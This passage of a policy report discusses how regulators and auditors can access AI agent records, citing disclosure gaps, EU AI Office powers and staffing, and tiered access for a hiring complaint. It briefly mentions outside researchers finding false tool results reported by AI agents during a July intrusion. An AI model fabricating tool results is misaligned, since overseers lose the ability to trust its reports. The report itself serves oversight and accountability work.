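Most outsiders know only what developers publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. These figures measure disclosure more than practice, since a company may keep excellent records without describing them in public.

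Outside access has already uncovered things that a company's own account left out or described differently. The METR and Redwood researchers uncovered the false tool results and the agents' main motive this way, but only within the limits that OpenAI set. A regulator with a legal right to the records would not need the company's permission to see them.

Besides the risks to customers' privacy and the risk of distillation, transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks and stolen passwords. These are strong arguments against publishing the records or sending them to many people, but much weaker ones against letting a few auditors read them on the developer's premises, as the METR and Redwood researchers did. The AI Office may use information collected through its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, and must take confidentiality into account when it publishes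 its decisions.

Access to records is also of little use to a regulator with too few people to read them. The July message board alone held more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 2,000 for each of the 36 people in the AI Office's unit. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the necessary legal powers but needs more resources, expertise and political support. The office could bring in outside experts or have AI models do much of the reading, at the risk of errors like those the METR and Redwood researchers encountered.

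How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. To investigate the applicant's complaint, an auditor could start with the hiring agent's note, the instructions to the subagent and the applicant's score, while the service withheld the other 59 applications. Comparing her treatment with theirs would require more records, but the service could remove the names. Such narrow access protects privacy and works well when the auditor already knows what to ask. It would have worked badly for the July intrusion, where the researchers found the false tool results only after OpenAI had given them a much larger set of transcripts.
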